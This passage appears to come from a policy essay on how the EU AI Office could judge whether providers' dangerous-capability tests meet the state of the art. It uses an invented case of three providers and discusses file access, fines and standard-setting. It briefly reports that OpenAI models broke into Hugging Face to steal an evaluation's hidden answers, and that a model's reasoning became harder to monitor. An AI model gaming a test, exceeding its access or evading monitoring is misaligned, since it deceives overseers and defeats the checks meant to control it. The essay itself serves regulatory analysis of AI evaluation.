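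The date of publication matters too, because a provider can hardly redo its tests when a better method comes out the week before release. The AI Office could expect providers to know about a significant method within a set period after its publication, such as three months. A shorter period would make sense for a method that reveals an immediate danger.

Cedar also should have known that its evaluator needed more access, but it could not have known about Birch's examples. Its testing was inadequate judged by published methods alone. Using those methods properly would still have led Cedar to the same conclusion, because 38% is well below 50%. All the evidence that Cedar's model is dangerous depends on the examples that Birch, its rival, kept secret.

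### When the better method is a rival's secret

Punishing Cedar for not using Birch's method would be unfair, because Cedar had no way to copy it. Cedar may not be allowed to see the method when it defends itself. But the regulator cannot ignore the 61%, because someone who wants to misuse Cedar's model might discover a similar technique, and the danger is the same whether or not Cedar was at fault.

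The Commission could separate the fine from the safety measures. It would base any fine on what Cedar could have known, namely the published techniques and the evaluator's refused requests. It would use the 61% only to ask Cedar for stronger safeguards under Article 93, which does not require negligence.

Cedar might reply that the distinction makes little practical difference because restrictions on its model could cost more than a fine. This is partly true, but the Commission can lift a restriction once Cedar has reduced the risk, and it can explain publicly that the restriction does not imply blame.

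A critic could also object that excusing Cedar rewards ignorance. If providers answer only for methods they could have known about, they have less reason to find better ones. The excuse should therefore not cover a provider that ignored published research, turned down an evaluator's reasonable request or avoided joining a group where members share methods.

### How Cedar could defend itself

Articles 5 to 9 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out the procedure. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

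Under Article 5, the Commission can investigate before it formally opens proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds that the provider appears to have broken the law. Officials might consider Cedar's case urgent because of the 61%, although Cedar would not yet have seen the file.

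Cedar can ask for the file once the Commission sends its preliminary findings. Article 8 entitles Cedar to every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Cedar's engineers might read that "another provider's method" raised the score to 61%, but find the next several pages blacked out.

The full documents go only to a limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Cedar hires from outside the company. These advisers cannot tell Cedar what they read. An adviser who joins Cedar or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it ends must inform the Commission and give assurances about confidentiality. The Commission can also require advisers to read some or all of the documents at its premises. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that a further set of draft rules takes the same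 approach, giving platform and model operators access only through outside advisers.

This arrangement protects Birch, but it makes Cedar's technical defence difficult. To find out whether the examples taught the model something new, an expert needs to see the examples and understand Cedar's training data well. The outside expert can see the examples and Cedar's engineers know the data, but the expert cannot explain to them why a particular question matters. Suitable experts are also scarce.

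Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a version that Cedar's staff may read, or for permission to bring in more advisers. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, when doing so is indispensable to Cedar's right to be heard. It first asks Birch, but it can set the terms itself if Birch refuses.

In exceptional circumstances, Article 8 also lets the Commission withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence. Birch's 2,000 examples might qualify, since they are commercially valuable and dangerous. But if nobody on Cedar's side can examine the examples, the Commission should not base a fine on the score obtained with them. It could ask a neutral expert to repeat the experiment, though Cedar would have to trust that expert's account.

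Cedar also has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so it may never learn how officials decided which methods counted as state of the art unless the findings explain this. A detailed explanation would make the decision fairer and easier for a court to review.

Under Article 9, the Commission can require Birch to justify its confidentiality claims document by document, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction. If Birch does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose material despite Birch's claim, Birch has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

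Companies that voluntarily supply documents for a case also agree to let the other side's advisers see them under Article 8. This is reasonable, because a company should not be able to accuse a rival in secret. But the rule may discourage Birch from telling the AI Office about weak testing elsewhere.

Finally, Article 7 gives Cedar at least 21 days to respond in writing. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The response can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Articles 5 to 9 do not provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is very little time to hire experts, obtain access and repeat a training experiment. Cedar can ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission should usually grant one in a case like this.

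If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the proceedings with a formal decision. The Commission can reopen them later, for example if Cedar gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the risks from its model changed significantly.

### What a fine could cost

Article 101 limits fines to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. If Cedar's turnover is €2 billion, its maximum fine is €60 million. If Alder's is €200 million, its maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, so the limit is proportionally harsher for a small provider.

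The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider made under the Code. Alder's fine should therefore depend partly on whether it quickly repeated the test properly. The Commission can also fine providers that refuse access to a model, ignore a requested measure or give incorrect answers to an information request. These breaches are much easier to prove than a failure to meet the state of the art, so a provider with a weak test may be more likely to be fined for a misleading answer about it than for the test itself.

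The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access to the model or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, normally up to ten years in total. A test run in October 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in 2036. By then, the test's methods will look primitive, so officials will need a good record of what providers could have known in 2026.

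### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The first formal requests, in August 2026, give some idea of what the AI Office considers important. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained that officials had already been in close contact with certain providers.

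The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, monitor their use after release, and respond to outside safety recommendations. They also covered how much access developers give outside evaluators, so Cedar would have had to explain its refusal to let the evaluator train the model. The questions suggest that the AI Office treats such access as part of compliance, but they do not show how much access it considers enough.

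The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents may test how far the Act applies. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation they were taking. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the AI Office may struggle to act on harm that occurs while a provider tests an unreleased model. The argument would help Alder and Cedar much less, because they have released their models and the AI Office is asking whether they assessed the risks properly beforehand.

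The AI Office has also begun to discuss a more demanding kind of outside evaluation. On 27 November, the European Commission invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The workshop will discuss the state of the art, including which models and records evaluators should see, when a provider may delay or redact a report, and whether evaluators may publish what access the provider refused them. If the AI Office later turns the results into guidance, a ten-day test like Cedar's will be harder to defend.

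None of these steps has yet produced a public decision on whether a provider's tests reflected the state of the art, so providers have to infer the standard from the questions the AI Office asks.

### Why a provider might prefer a weaker test

Suppose Cedar could have tested its model properly for €1 million. It estimates a 30% chance that the test would have revealed a danger and delayed the release, and that delay would have cost €50 million. The expected cost of better testing is €1 million + 0.3 × €50 million, or €16 million. If the maximum fine is €60 million, better testing saves money only if Cedar expects more than a 27% chance of the full fine. If the Commission would also restrict the model, costing Cedar another €100 million, the break-even chance falls to 10%.

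These figures are invented and leave out the harm to the public, which is the main reason for testing. But they suggest that the threat of restrictions, combined with occasional surprise tests, may influence providers more than fines alone would.

Providers also have reasons not to publish better methods. If Birch publishes its technique, the AI Office can expect every provider to use it, and Birch cannot quietly drop it when a future model scores too high. Rivals would gain know-how that might help them build better products. Birch could avoid these consequences by keeping the method secret, and a provider could avoid even more by never looking for better methods.

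But Birch could also gain from publishing. It already pays for the method, so a stricter standard would mainly raise its rivals' costs. Birch would have a say in how the standard develops, and customers might trust Birch more. Developers sometimes choose the less flattering option, as OpenAI does when it counts refusals as correct answers.

A provider might also fear that a serious incident would harm it far more than a delayed release. That fear is probably a strong incentive for a company with a reputation to protect, but a weaker one for a company that is short of money and needs to release its next model quickly.

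The Commission could encourage developers to re-test older models by promising that a poor result on a new, stricter test will not by itself count as evidence of earlier negligence. Without this promise, Birch's lawyers might advise against re-testing. The promise should cover only fines, so that the Commission could still act if the new test revealed a danger.

### Making the standard clearer

A technical standard would give providers the most certainty, because following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed an EU group to develop standards for evaluating general-purpose models and update them as the risks change. A permanent group could work faster than the usual standards bodies, but it would still need time to agree on standards. A standard would probably have caught Alder's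 treatment of refusals but would be much less likely to include a technique as new as Birch's.

Published criteria for rigorous testing are available sooner. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for benchmarks and human uplift studies, and organises them into four stages, from designing the evaluation to documenting it. It draws on fields with longer experience of experiments, such as psychology, economics and biology. If the AI Office endorsed such a list, a provider could check its test before release, and officials could apply the same criteria to every provider. The main weakness is that a test can satisfy good general criteria and still use an outdated elicitation technique.

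The AI Office could also give every provider's model the same secret test. It would then have comparable scores for Alder, Birch and Cedar without relying on any company's choice of questions. But a blind spot in the shared test could affect every result, and the AI Office would have to protect the questions and replace them regularly. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks to identify systemic risks, but describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development. A common test would therefore work better as a check on providers' own tests than a replacement for them.

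Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic and argues that the next version of the Code should instead make providers' judgement calls visible. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers make these calls, perhaps following the Code's existing stages from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would place each decision, and the principles behind it, in this taxonomy. They could still decide as they wished, but the AI Office could see which companies made similar choices and ask the outliers to explain theirs.

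Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the monitoring was less reliable. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. She argues that more evaluators or better science would not automatically resolve this. Additional evaluators would still grade the model against standards that providers set, and better methods alone cannot settle what "harmful" or "good evaluation" means.

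In the invented case, the taxonomy would show that Alder counted refusals as wrong answers and that Cedar did not allow further training. If it listed further training as a decision point, Cedar would also learn that it needed a reason for skipping this step, without seeing how Birch does it. This would remove some of the unfairness with very little downside.

The taxonomy would not show officials which choice was right, and providers might fill it in with standard phrases their lawyers had approved. It also cannot include choices that nobody outside a company has thought of. Martino Lena's examples all come from public documents, so a first version is feasible, but it would omit anything companies have never disclosed. The AI Office could start with the taxonomy and published criteria, which require few staff, and use a common test for the few models that concern it most.

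### Lessons from industrial emissions

The EU already has a way to use companies' confidential data to develop a published standard. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, large industrial sites need permits based on the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution. A bureau of the Joint Research Centre in Seville collects detailed data from operating plants and discusses it with officials, industry and environmental groups. The Commission then adopts conclusions that describe the techniques and the emission levels plants can achieve with them. Existing plants generally have four years to comply.

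Since a 2024 revision, the directive has allowed only the Commission, public officials, and health and environmental groups to see confidential business information, and all of them must sign non-disclosure agreements. Competitors cannot see this information, but they can see the published emission levels and choose any technique that meets them.

The directive also defines "available" in a way that would help Cedar. To count as available, a technique must be developed enough for the industry to use at a reasonable cost, and it must be reasonably accessible to the operator. A secret technique that one company refuses to share would not easily meet this test. The Code's definition of the state of the art has no such limit.

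The AI Office could borrow the idea of publishing what a good method achieves without revealing the method. It could give each provider the same openly available model and a set of practice questions, and ask it to get the highest score it can. Suppose Alder's team reaches 28%, Cedar's 34% and Birch's 52%. The AI Office could announce that it expects competent elicitation to reach at least 45% on this model. Cedar would know before its next release that its methods were too weak, so if it failed to improve them, it could no longer claim that it had no way of knowing.

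This would work less well than it does for emissions. Instruments can measure a plant's emissions in agreed units, but an evaluation score depends on the questions. A team might also tune its method to the practice model without getting better at testing its own model, so the AI Office would need to change the practice model and the questions often.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve for AI developers. The directive covers tens of thousands of sites, so published figures rarely reveal one company's secrets, but so few companies provide models with systemic risk that a competitor may guess who achieved the 52%. An AI developer's best elicitation methods may exist only inside the company, whereas industrial plants can usually buy filters and other equipment from specialist suppliers.

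The emissions process is also far too slow for AI. Reviewing the techniques for a single industry can take several years, while developers now release leading models within weeks of each other. The AI Office would have to update its expected score at least every few months, with much less time for consultation. Providers would probably complain about the short notice, but a standard that took years to agree on would describe tests that no longer measure what current models can do.
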